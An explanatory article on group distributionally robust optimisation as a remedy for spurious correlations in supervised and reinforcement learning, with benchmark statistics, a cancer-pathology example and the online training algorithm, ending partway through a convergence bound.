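# Group distributionally robust optimisation against spurious correlation, in supervised learning and in reinforcement learning

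## Spurious correlation and training on the average

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a machine-learning model to minimise the loss on the worst-performing group of examples instead of the average loss over all of them. Its best-known use is against spurious correlations, in which a feature of the input, called a *spurious attribute*, goes with the correct label in the training data but does not make it correct. In a common example, a model learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows are on grass and most camels are on sand. The model can label most of these photographs correctly by using only the ground, but it then fails on a cow in a desert. The ground is the spurious attribute, and cows on sand and camels on grass are the *conflicting groups*, where the attribute points to the wrong label.

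The usual way to train such a model is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A developer has $n$ inputs $x_i$ with their correct labels $y_i$, and a model whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. A loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong each prediction is. ERM chooses the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

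Every example has the same weight, $1/n$. If future cases come from the same distribution as the training data, a low average loss on the training data should carry over to them. But the formula does not distinguish a feature that makes a label correct from one that happens to accompany the label.

### Why ERM picks up the cue

Sometimes the true feature only partly determines the label. If the animal is half hidden, for example, the ground adds information that a model should use to minimise its average loss. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why ERM also fails on easier tasks, where the animal's shape fully determines the label. They studied linear classifiers trained by gradient descent, which lowers the loss through many small changes to the weights, and found two causes, a geometric skew and a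 statistical skew.

The geometric skew concerns the classifier that training approaches in the long run. When a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient descent under the usual losses converges to the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct label. Fitting more examples takes larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this on standard image datasets and suspect that bigger samples simply contain more odd cases. That makes the cue a cheap option: some weight on the ground deals with most of the cows and camels at once, and the shape then has to do the full work only for the few animals on the wrong ground. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest shape-only weights that fit the whole training set, and $w_{\text{min}}$ the smallest that fit the conflicting groups alone. If the ground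 takes the values +1 and −1, its weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ in the max-margin classifier satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert} - 1$$

As the conflicting groups shrink, the ratio under the root falls towards 0 and $w_{\text{sp}}$ rises to about 1. Switching the ground then lowers a score of about 1 by about 2, which flips the prediction. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) describes a related bias, in which the max-margin objective favours directions where the data vary strongly. Rescaling all directions to equal variance removes this bias.

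The statistical skew arises from the way training unfolds over time, even where the geometry is harmless. At the start all examples have roughly the same loss, so the first steps move the weights along the average of label times input. If the ground agrees with the label in a fraction $p$ of the examples, these steps change its weight in proportion to $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is zero at $p = 0.5$ and 0.9 at $p = 0.95$. Later steps correct this only slowly because gradients shrink as the loss falls, and the influence of the ground relative to the shape fades like $1/\ln t$ in training time $t$.

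To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made a dataset in which every image appeared twice, once with the cue matching the label and once with the cue contradicting it. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so they don't change the dataset's geometry, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the cue.

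Unlike linear classifiers, neural networks learn their own features. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer network on a task where the label depends on whether two input bits differ, so neither bit alone predicts it. A third bit has no part in the rule but usually agrees with the label. They proved that the network learns the third bit first, and exponentially fast, and that this then suppresses learning of the true rule, because most examples already have a large margin and contribute little further gradient. As the input dimension grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority, even with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule if the third bit were absent.

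The full proof requires an extreme correlation, in which the minority share shrinks to zero. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, but it is more hopeful. It suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule, though it also keeps the spurious feature. Some of the less demanding remedies depend on this, because they assume that an ERM model has learned the true feature but underuses it.

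### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Testing on fresh data often fails to reveal the problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains that validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, so the shortcut keeps working throughout model selection and evaluation. Its examples include an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture and a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays.

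The arithmetic of averages does the rest. If group $g$ holds $n_g$ of the $n$ test examples and the model has accuracy $\text{Acc}_g$ on it, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{Acc}_g$$

A group that makes up 1% of the data can lower average accuracy by at most one percentage point, even if the model gets every case in it wrong.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) therefore divides the data by both label and spurious attribute. Each pair of a label and an attribute value is one *group*, so two labels and two attribute values give four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy on any group, $\min_g \text{Acc}_g$. Someone has to suspect the attribute beforehand and record its value for each example. In the paper's setting, the training procedure has these group labels, but the model does not receive them as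 an input at test time.

A gap in accuracy between two groups with the same label but different attributes suggests that the model relies on the spurious cue. Low worst-group accuracy alone is not enough to show this, since a group may be hard for other reasons.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Three datasets from that work became standard tests. Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM models reach high average accuracy on all three but far lower worst-group accuracy. The training-set group counts below come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023).

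| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land background | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| | landbird | water background | 184 | 3.8% |
| | waterbird | land background | 56 | 1.2% |
| | waterbird | water background | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| CelebA | not blond | female | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| | not blond | male | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| | blond | female | 22,880 | 14.1% |
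| | blond | male | 1,387 | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% |
| | contradiction | negation | 11,158 | 5.4% |
| | entailment | no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% |
| | entailment | negation | 1,521 | 0.7% |
| | neutral | no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% |
| | neutral | negation | 1,992 | 1.0% |

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, so Sagawa and colleagues could control the cue, which is the background. They cut out birds from photographs in an existing bird dataset and pasted each one onto a new scene, either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set of 4,795 images, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background.

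A rule that predicts the label from the background alone gets 95% of these training images right. Breaking accuracy down by label does not expose the problem, because the rule is right on 95% of the waterbirds and 95% of the landbirds. Breaking it down by background helps little, since accuracy is 98% on land and 85% on water. Only a breakdown by both label and background shows that the rule is wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

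The validation and test sets of Waterbirds show each kind of bird on land and on water equally often, because a skewed split would leave too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy reliably. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compute average accuracy by weighting the accuracy on each group by that group's share of the training set. They also warn that the balanced validation set makes it easier to choose training settings than it would be in practice. Delzer and Bender kept the correlation in their validation data for realism, and found that having so few minority examples made model selection unreliable. Waterbirds also has wrong labels, as LaBonte and colleagues note, so small differences between high scores are not very reliable.

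CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, 162,770 of them in the training set. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. The correlation occurs naturally in the data. Only 2% of the men and 24% of the women are blond, so a model can use gender to predict, almost always correctly, that a man is not blond, but it cannot use gender to tell which women are. A model that relies on gender in this way fails on blond men, whom blond women outnumber by 16 to 1. The test set contains only 180 blond men, so a single photograph changes the accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point.

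MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. The model must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The spurious attribute is the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the hypothesis. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced this cue to how the data was collected. For each premise, crowd workers had to write one sentence that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. A quick way to write the last is to add a negation.

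Such habits leave a lot of information about the label in the hypothesis. A simple text classifier that never saw the premise labelled 53.9% of one MultiNLI test set correctly, against 35.4% for always giving the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set by whether this classifier was right. The best of three full models that they retrained scored 77.0% overall, with 87.6% on the pairs the classifier got right and 64.1% on the pairs it got wrong. These are not groups defined by label and attribute, since the split lumps together every cue that the simple classifier could find, but the overall figure hides the same kind of gap.

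Sagawa and colleagues pooled the public data and split it again, with larger validation and test sets so that they could measure performance on rare groups. This left 206,175 training pairs. About 7% of these contain one of the four negation words, and 76% of those are contradictions. Here too, the cue works in only one direction, because 84% of contradictions have no negation word and a model needs some other way to recognise them. Of the groups that conflict with the cue, only the neutral and entailment pairs with a negation word are rare, and the entailments are the smaller group, with 1,521 pairs.

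### A case from cancer pathology

Benchmarks do not show how much this matters in practice. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2026), by Muhammad Dawood and colleagues at the University of Warwick and elsewhere, examines the question in cancer pathology. It studies models that predict from a microscope image of a tumour whether the tumour carries a certain mutation or other molecular marker, which otherwise takes a laboratory test to determine. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

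The University of Warwick's March 2026 press statement, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, gives the BRAF gene as an example. BRAF mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a separate abnormality of the tumour's DNA. A model can learn to predict BRAF status from signs of MSI, and its predictions become unreliable when a tumour has one without the other. Unlike a pasted background, MSI is a real feature of the tumour, but the model is supposed to detect the BRAF mutation itself.

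The researchers tested for this by measuring accuracy within strata of patients, such as only MSI-positive tumours or only high-grade breast cancers. Within a stratum, the suspected cue is the same for every patient, so it cannot help separate mutated from unmutated tumours. Accuracy fell substantially, and The Pathologist reports similar drops after stratifying by tumour grade or by the overall number of mutations. Harder cases in a stratum could also lower accuracy without any shortcut, but a second comparison also suggests that the models used one. According to the University of Warwick, the models scored just over 80% on certain tasks, while the grade that pathologists already assign to the tumour gave about 75% by itself.

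### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the consequences of its actions instead of from labelled examples. At each step an *agent*, such as a robot controller or a language model that operates software, observes the *state* of its environment and takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that measures how good the outcome was. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses actions. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and the *return* is its total reward. Training usually adjusts the policy to raise the average return, so rare cases have little influence, as in ERM. In this setting, a spurious attribute is correlated with the correct action. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) defines groups following Sagawa and colleagues, for agents that choose between a web search and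 a Python interpreter.

A supervised dataset, however, stays the same throughout training, while a reinforcement learning agent's data change with its policy, which picks the actions and influences which states the agent reaches. An agent that settles early on one action whenever a cue is present gets little experience of the alternatives, so it may seldom see evidence that another action would have been better.

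## The worst-group objective

ERM assumes that future cases will come in the same proportions as the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces this assumption with a set of distributions that the model might face, called the *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{Q}$. Training then looks for the model with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in the set:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

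Here $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}$ is the average over cases drawn from $Q$, and $\sup$ is the largest value this average can take. The formula describes a game in which a learner chooses a model and an imaginary adversary then chooses the distribution on which that model does worst.

DRO is appealing because it guarantees that the model's expected loss on the test distribution cannot exceed the worst-case loss over $\mathcal{Q}$, provided that the test distribution lies in $\mathcal{Q}$. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, point out that this bound holds even though the test distribution is unknown during training. If $\mathcal{Q}$ is too small, it may leave out the test distribution, but if it is too large, it trains the model for cases that will never occur.

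### From all mixtures to one group

Group DRO builds its uncertainty set from groups. Suppose the training data come from $m$ groups, and let $P_g$ be the distribution of cases within group $g$. The uncertainty set contains every mixture of these groups:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0, \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1 \Big\}$$

The adversary can change how common each group is, but not what the examples within a group look like. In Waterbirds, it could raise the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 50% or 100%. The possible weights $q$ form a simplex. With three groups, this is a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one group.

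Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the expected loss on group $g$. The expected loss on a mixture is then the weighted average $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$. For a fixed model the group losses are fixed numbers, so this average is a linear function of the weights, and it can never exceed the largest group loss:

$$\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta) \;\le\; \max_{g} L_g(\theta) \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g \;=\; \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

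Putting all the weight on the worst group reaches this limit. If the group losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, for example, moving any weight away from the last group lowers the average. The adversary therefore never needs to mix groups, and the objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g \in \{1,\dots,m\}} \; L_g(\theta)$$

In practice, the average loss over a group's $n_g$ training examples replaces $L_g(\theta)$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) states the problem in this form and shows that, when the groups are of equal size, it is a special case of a broader DRO problem.

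The objective no longer depends on each group's share of the training data. The 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land, because the objective averages the loss within each group before taking the maximum over groups. The weighted version is still useful for computation, since the training algorithm can adjust $q$ gradually while it takes gradient steps on $\theta$.

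### A background rule and a shape rule

Suppose that 95% of the training images belong to matching groups, where the background indicates the correct label, and the other 5% belong to conflicting groups. The model can learn either of two rules. The background rule is right on every matching image and wrong on every conflicting one. The shape rule ignores the background and is right on 90% of the images in each group, because some animals are hard to make out.

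| Accuracy | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Matching groups | 100% | 90% |
| Conflicting groups | 0% | 90% |
| Average on the training mixture | 95% | 90% |
| Worst group | 0% | 90% |
| Balanced test set | 50% | 90% |

The average accuracy of the background rule is $0.95 \times 100\% + 0.05 \times 0\% = 95\%$. On a balanced test set, where half the images come from conflicting groups, its accuracy falls to 50%. The shape rule stays at 90% on any mixture of groups.

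If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the background rule has an average loss of 0.05 and a worst-group loss of 1, while the shape rule has a loss of 0.10 on both measures. ERM therefore selects the background rule, and group DRO selects the shape rule. More data with the same composition would not change ERM's choice, because ERM selects the shape rule only when conflicting images make up more than 10% of the training set. Group DRO selects the shape rule whatever their share, provided there are enough conflicting images to estimate the loss on them.

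The shape rule is robust to a change in the mixture, but it makes twice as many errors as the background rule if the test data have the same mixture as the training data. Whether the robustness justifies the extra errors depends on how likely the mixture is to change and how much harm failures in a rare group would do. Real training is less clear-cut than this example, because a neural network can combine both cues and training usually minimises a smooth loss instead of counting errors.

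### Why a ball around the training data can be too pessimistic

Earlier work on DRO often used a *divergence ball* as the uncertainty set. This is the set of all distributions within some distance $\delta$ of the training distribution $P$, according to a measure such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A divergence ball requires no group labels, and the adversary can give more weight to any individual example as long as the reweighted distribution stays within $\delta$ of $P$.

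This freedom causes trouble in classification. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that if the loss counts errors, the worst-case error over such a ball ranks models in the same order as their average error, as long as the worst-case error is below 100%. Every error has the same loss, so the adversary moves as much weight as it can onto the errors, whatever group they come from. The resulting worst-case error depends only on the original error rate.

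For a KL ball, a rule with average error $\varepsilon$ has a worst-case error $e$ that satisfies

$$e \ln\frac{e}{\varepsilon} + (1-e)\ln\frac{1-e}{1-\varepsilon} = \delta$$

until $e$ reaches 1. With $\delta = 0.5$, the value that Hu and colleagues used in their experiments, the background rule's error rises from 5% to about 38% and the shape rule's from 10% to about 50%. DRO with this ball would still choose the background rule.

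A larger ball does not help. At a radius of about 3.0, the ball includes a test set made up only of conflicting images, on which the background rule is always wrong. But it also includes a test set made up only of the animals that the shape rule gets wrong, so both rules have a worst-case error of 100%. The ball is too pessimistic because it includes this second test set on the same terms as a change of background, even though nobody expects to meet only the hardest animals.

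Training with a smooth loss does not avoid the problem. Hu and colleagues showed that a solution of the ball-based problem also solves ordinary average-loss training with a steeper loss function, which makes the model more sensitive to outliers. Their argument depends on the smooth training loss differing from the error count used at test time, so it does not apply to regression, where the training and test losses can be the same.

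DRO without group labels sometimes works. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) reports that this approach is more conservative than methods that have information about particular subpopulations, but can still perform well. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) controlled the worst case over all subpopulations of a given size and obtained models that did well on unseen subpopulations in tasks such as predicting wine quality and recidivism.

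### What groups add

Hu and colleagues proposed to restrict the adversary. The user sorts the training examples into groups, using knowledge of what might change between training and test, and the adversary must give every example in a group the same weight. It can no longer pick out individual errors. For one choice of divergence and a small enough $\delta$, the worst-case loss then has a simple form:

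$$\text{worst-case loss} = \bar{L}(\theta) + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_{g} \alpha_g \big(L_g(\theta) - \bar{L}(\theta)\big)^2}$$

Here $\alpha_g$ is the training share of group $g$ and $\bar{L}$ is the average loss. The second term measures how much the loss varies between groups. The shape rule has the same error in every group, so its worst-case error stays at 10%. The background rule has an average error of 5%, but the standard deviation across groups is about 22 percentage points, so its worst-case error exceeds 10% once $\delta$ exceeds about 0.053. With that budget, the adversary can double the share of conflicting images from 5% to 10%, the share at which ERM would also switch to the shape rule.

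Hu and colleagues tested the idea with linear classifiers. In four of their comparisons, each label covered several subcategories, such as different handwritten digits, and the test mixture of subcategories could shift. On all four datasets, ball-based DRO had a higher worst-case error than ERM, and group-based DRO had a lower one. On a dataset of letters, the worst-case errors were 52.1% for ERM, 60.1% for ball-based DRO and 43.0% for group-based DRO. However, the average error on the original mixture rose from 17.5% with ERM to 34.2% with group-based DRO.

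Oren and colleagues applied the same idea to language models, where the groups were topics. They measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity on Yelp reviews was 32 for a model trained only on those reviews and 43 for a model trained on a mixture of 10% reviews and 90% news.

Oren and colleagues first considered guarding against every subpopulation above a certain size. This protects rare but valid sentences, but it also gives weight to ungrammatical ones, since the adversary can group the oddest sentences in the corpus into one subpopulation. They therefore automatically sorted the sentences into ten topics and let the adversary change only the topic shares, up to a cap. They also measured the loss on each topic relative to a simple model of that topic, because topics that are inherently hard to predict would otherwise dominate training.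 On the mixture with 10% reviews, their method lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with standard training. When they removed the topics and let the adversary choose individual sentences, perplexity rose above 80.

The cap in this method limits a topic's share to $1/\alpha$ times its share in training. If $\alpha$ is no larger than the share of the rarest topic, the cap has no effect and the uncertainty set contains all mixtures, as in group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues used this full set, which they describe as wider than the usual ball but with fewer degrees of freedom. In Waterbirds, the adversary can choose any shares for the four groups that sum to 1, so it controls three independent numbers.

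### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only mixtures of the given groups. Even for these mixtures, it concerns the true loss on each group, which can be much higher than the training loss when the group is small.

A model trained on the worst-group objective can still rely on a spurious cue that was not used to define the groups. Suppose a developer groups bird photographs by label and background, and a watermark appears on most waterbird photographs, equally often on land and on water, but on few landbird photographs. The watermark then predicts the label well in every group and in every mixture of the groups, so a model that relies on it can have a low worst-group loss and still fail when the watermark disappears.

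Removing one cue can even make a model rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found this on ImageNet and on UrbanCars, an image dataset whose two spurious attributes are the background and a second object. *ExMap* (2024) reports an example from UrbanCars with deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer using group labels. Retraining against the background cue reduced reliance on the background but made the model rely more on the object than an ERM model did. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) tested the same method on images with a labelled style cue and an unlabelled colour cue, and the method's performance dropped considerably when colour was strongly correlated with the label. These experiments did not use group DRO, but its objective also fails to account for cues missing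 from the group labels.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a linear model in which the true feature and each cue have a fixed strength. The model classifies a group correctly if the true feature and the cues that point to the right label together outweigh the cues that point to the wrong one. If the true feature has strength 1.0, the background 0.8 and the object 1.5, the model is right on images where only the object is misleading, because $1.0 + 0.8 - 1.5 = 0.3$ is positive. If training removes the background cue, which had helped offset the misleading object, the total falls to $1.0 - 1.5 = -0.5$ and the model is wrong.

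In this model, removing a cue never lowers accuracy on the worst of all the possible groups. In the example, images where both cues mislead go from $-1.3$ to $-0.5$, which is closer to correct but still wrong. So a particular group can get worse without any change in the overall worst case. Alavi studied models trained on inputs edited to randomise a cue, so the result does not carry over directly to group DRO. In both settings, though, two different causal explanations can produce exactly the same training data and still imply different answers about which feature will remain reliable, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge of the cue or some other information.

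Group DRO also cannot protect a group that is absent from training. If the training set had no conflicting images, the maximum would be taken over the matching groups alone. The background rule would then have a worst-group accuracy of 100%, against 90% for the shape rule, so group DRO would choose the background rule, just as ERM does. Some robustness may carry over to data that resemble a known group, although the guarantee does not cover such data. Oren and colleagues found a 4-point improvement in perplexity on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not part of the training mixture.

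### Shifts inside a group

A group can also change internally. The 56 waterbirds on land in the training set may not represent all the waterbirds that a model will meet on land. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, a paper at the ICLR conference in 2026, extended group DRO to cover such changes. Their uncertainty set lets the adversary choose the group shares and also replace each group's distribution $P_g$ with a nearby distribution $Q_g$:

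$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g Q_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0, \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1, \; W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \le \epsilon_g \text{ for all } g \Big\}, \qquad \epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

$W_\infty$ is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the examples in one distribution must move to turn it into another. In effect, the adversary may move each example by at most $\epsilon_g$ without changing its label. Jo and colleagues measure this movement in the network's internal representation, just before the final layer, where distances reflect content better than pixel differences do. They chose a Wasserstein distance because a divergence ball around a finite training set contains only reweightings of the examples already in the set. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions with new examples, such as a bird slightly different from all those in the training set.

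Smaller groups get a larger radius because their few examples represent the group less reliably. In Waterbirds, the radius for the 56 waterbirds on land is about eight times that for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives group DRO again. Training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. To do this, it first shifts each example in the direction that increases its loss, then adjusts the group weights based on the resulting losses.

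To test the method, Jo and colleagues changed one minority group in each of three datasets between training and testing:

- **Waterbirds:** the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl, such as mallards, in training and all seabirds, such as gulls and pelicans, in testing.
- **CelebA:** the blond men had no glasses in training and all wore glasses in testing.
- **Coloured MNIST:** the task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with colour as the spurious attribute. The images of one minority group were upright in training and rotated by 90 degrees in testing.

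The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs. The Waterbirds figures use corrected labels, because three landbird species are mislabelled as waterbirds in the original dataset.

| Dataset | Group DRO, no shift | Hierarchical method, no shift | Group DRO, shifted | Hierarchical method, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 94.1% | 95.1% | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 90.4% | 59.8% | 72.1% |
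| Coloured MNIST | 73.1% | 73.6% | 65.9% | 71.8% |

The result is clearest on CelebA, where glasses lower group DRO's score by almost 30 percentage points. The hierarchical method recovers about 12 of those points and loses 1.1 points of average accuracy, but it still scores well below its own result without the shift. The gain on Coloured MNIST is less certain, because group DRO's results there had a standard deviation of 8.2 points across the three runs. Without a shift, the two methods score similarly on all three datasets.

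The radius $\epsilon$ is hard to choose because nobody knows in advance how much a group will change. Jo and colleagues chose it without using the shifted test data. They ordered each group's training examples by similarity, held out the fifth at one end or the other for validation, and chose the radius that gave the best accuracy on the minority group. Among waterbirds, the two ends differed in beak length, so holding out one end imitates a modest change within a group. This procedure cannot test whether the radius is large enough for a change unlike any variation in the training data.

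Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method in parallel in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* and tested it on financial data. Their uncertainty set has two layers, a Wasserstein ball around each group's distribution and all mixtures of distributions drawn from those balls. *TPO* (2026) uses the same two layers to train language models on preference data.

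The group layer is still needed with this extra protection. Jo and colleagues also tried a single Wasserstein ball around the whole training distribution, without treating groups separately. On the shifted versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, this method had much lower worst-group accuracy than the hierarchical method at every radius they tried. They attribute the gap to the fact that a single ball does not explicitly allow for changes in group shares and uses the same radius for a group of 56 examples as for a group of thousands.

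## The training algorithm

Neural networks train through many small updates, each based on a few examples. The maximum over groups does not fit this pattern well, since finding the worst group exactly would take a pass over the whole training set after every update. The weighted form of the objective avoids the problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta)$$

Training can now alternate small updates to $\theta$, which lower the weighted loss, with small updates by the adversary, which raise it by shifting weight to high-loss groups. If the weights stayed fixed, this would be ordinary training on reweighted data.

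### One step, line by line

The online algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues starts with equal weights, $q_g = 1/m$, and repeats five lines:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, each with probability $1/m$.
2. Draw an example $(x, y)$ from that group.
3. Raise the group's weight: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp\big(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta; x, y)\big)$.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
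5. Update the model: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; x, y)$.

The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the group weights and the model change, respectively. In line 5, $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. An example from a group with weight 0.5 moves the model ten times as far as one with the same gradient from a group with weight 0.05. Averaged over the random choice of group, the update follows the gradient of the weighted loss.

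The exponential in line 3 comes from a trade-off. Suppose the adversary knows every group loss and wants to raise the weighted loss without moving far from its old weights. With the KL divergence as the measure of distance, it maximises

$$\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) - \frac{1}{\eta_q} \sum_g q_g \ln \frac{q_g}{q_g^{\text{old}}}$$

over weights that sum to 1. The solution is $q_g \propto q_g^{\text{old}} \exp(\eta_q L_g(\theta))$, which is the update in lines 3 and 4. It is known as *exponentiated gradient ascent*, because $L_g$ is the gradient of the weighted loss with respect to $q_g$.

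In practice, Sagawa and colleagues used batches of examples instead of single ones, and added momentum, which carries part of each model update into the next. The algorithm took less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data, since computing losses and gradients takes most of the time in both.

### A worked update

Suppose a batch contains examples from all four groups, with average losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.5. The weights start at 0.25 each, and the step size $\eta_q$ is 1. The exponentials of the losses are 1.22, 1.35, 1.65 and 4.48, which sum to 8.70. The equal starting weights cancel, so dividing each exponential by the sum gives new weights of about 0.14, 0.16, 0.19 and 0.52. The weighted loss rises from 0.625 to about 0.94, still well below the 1.5 it would reach if the adversary put all its weight on the last group.

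The table shows the weights after one update with other step sizes.

| Step size $\eta_q$ | Loss 0.2 | Loss 0.3 | Loss 0.5 | Loss 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.250 | 0.252 |
| 0.1 | 0.239 | 0.242 | 0.247 | 0.272 |
| 1 | 0.140 | 0.155 | 0.189 | 0.515 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.989 |

A single update with a step size of 5 comes close to selecting only the worst group, while one with a step size of 0.01 barely changes the weights. Small updates accumulate, however. If the losses stayed the same, 100 updates at 0.01 would give the same weights as one update at 1, because each group's weight depends on the exponential of its accumulated loss. If the step size is too small for the length of training, the weights stay close to equal, and the rare groups get little emphasis beyond what equal weighting gives them.

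### Why the weights change gradually

An earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues selected the groups with the worst average loss at each iteration, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.50 and 0.51. Picking the worst group puts all the weight on the second group, and a tiny change in either loss can switch all the weight to the first. An exponential update from equal weights, with a step size of 1, gives the groups weights of 0.4975 and 0.5025.

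Such switches are harmful because the measured losses are noisy. A random batch of 128 Waterbirds images contains one or two waterbirds on land on average, so one hard image can make that group look worst. With a step size of 0.01, a loss of 3 on that image raises the group's weight by only about 3%, and the noise tends to average out over many updates.

Updating the group weights gradually also lets the model settle on a compromise between groups. At the solution with the lowest worst-group loss, two groups often have equal losses and opposing gradients, which cancel under suitable weights. An algorithm that uses one group's gradient at a time keeps stepping back and forth unless the model's step size shrinks.

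But because the updates accumulate, an inherently hard group keeps gaining weight even if further training cannot lower its loss. With the four losses above held fixed and a step size of 0.01, the last group would have 99% of the weight after 500 updates. *CTC-DRO* (2025) addresses this problem in speech recognition across languages by giving smaller increases to groups whose weight is already high. *STaR-DRO* (2026) compares groups by relative difficulty instead of raw loss. It also gives a group extra emphasis only for the weight it has above an equal share, up to a limit, so groups that are not currently hard keep their normal influence on training.

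### The convergence bound

Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges when the loss is convex in $\theta$, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Linear classifiers with standard losses meet this condition. Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the models over all $T$ steps, and let $\varepsilon_T$ be the gap between its worst-group loss and the lowest worst-group loss that any allowed $\theta$ achieves. Then

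$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \;\le\; \frac{2\sqrt{10}\; m}{\sqrt{T}}\; \sqrt{(\log m)\, B_\ell^2 + (B_\Theta B_\nabla)^2}$$

- $m$ is the number of groups and $T$ the number of steps.
- $B_\Theta$ is the largest allowed size of $\theta$, which limits how far the model may have to move.
- $B_\nabla$ is the largest gradient that any example can produce.
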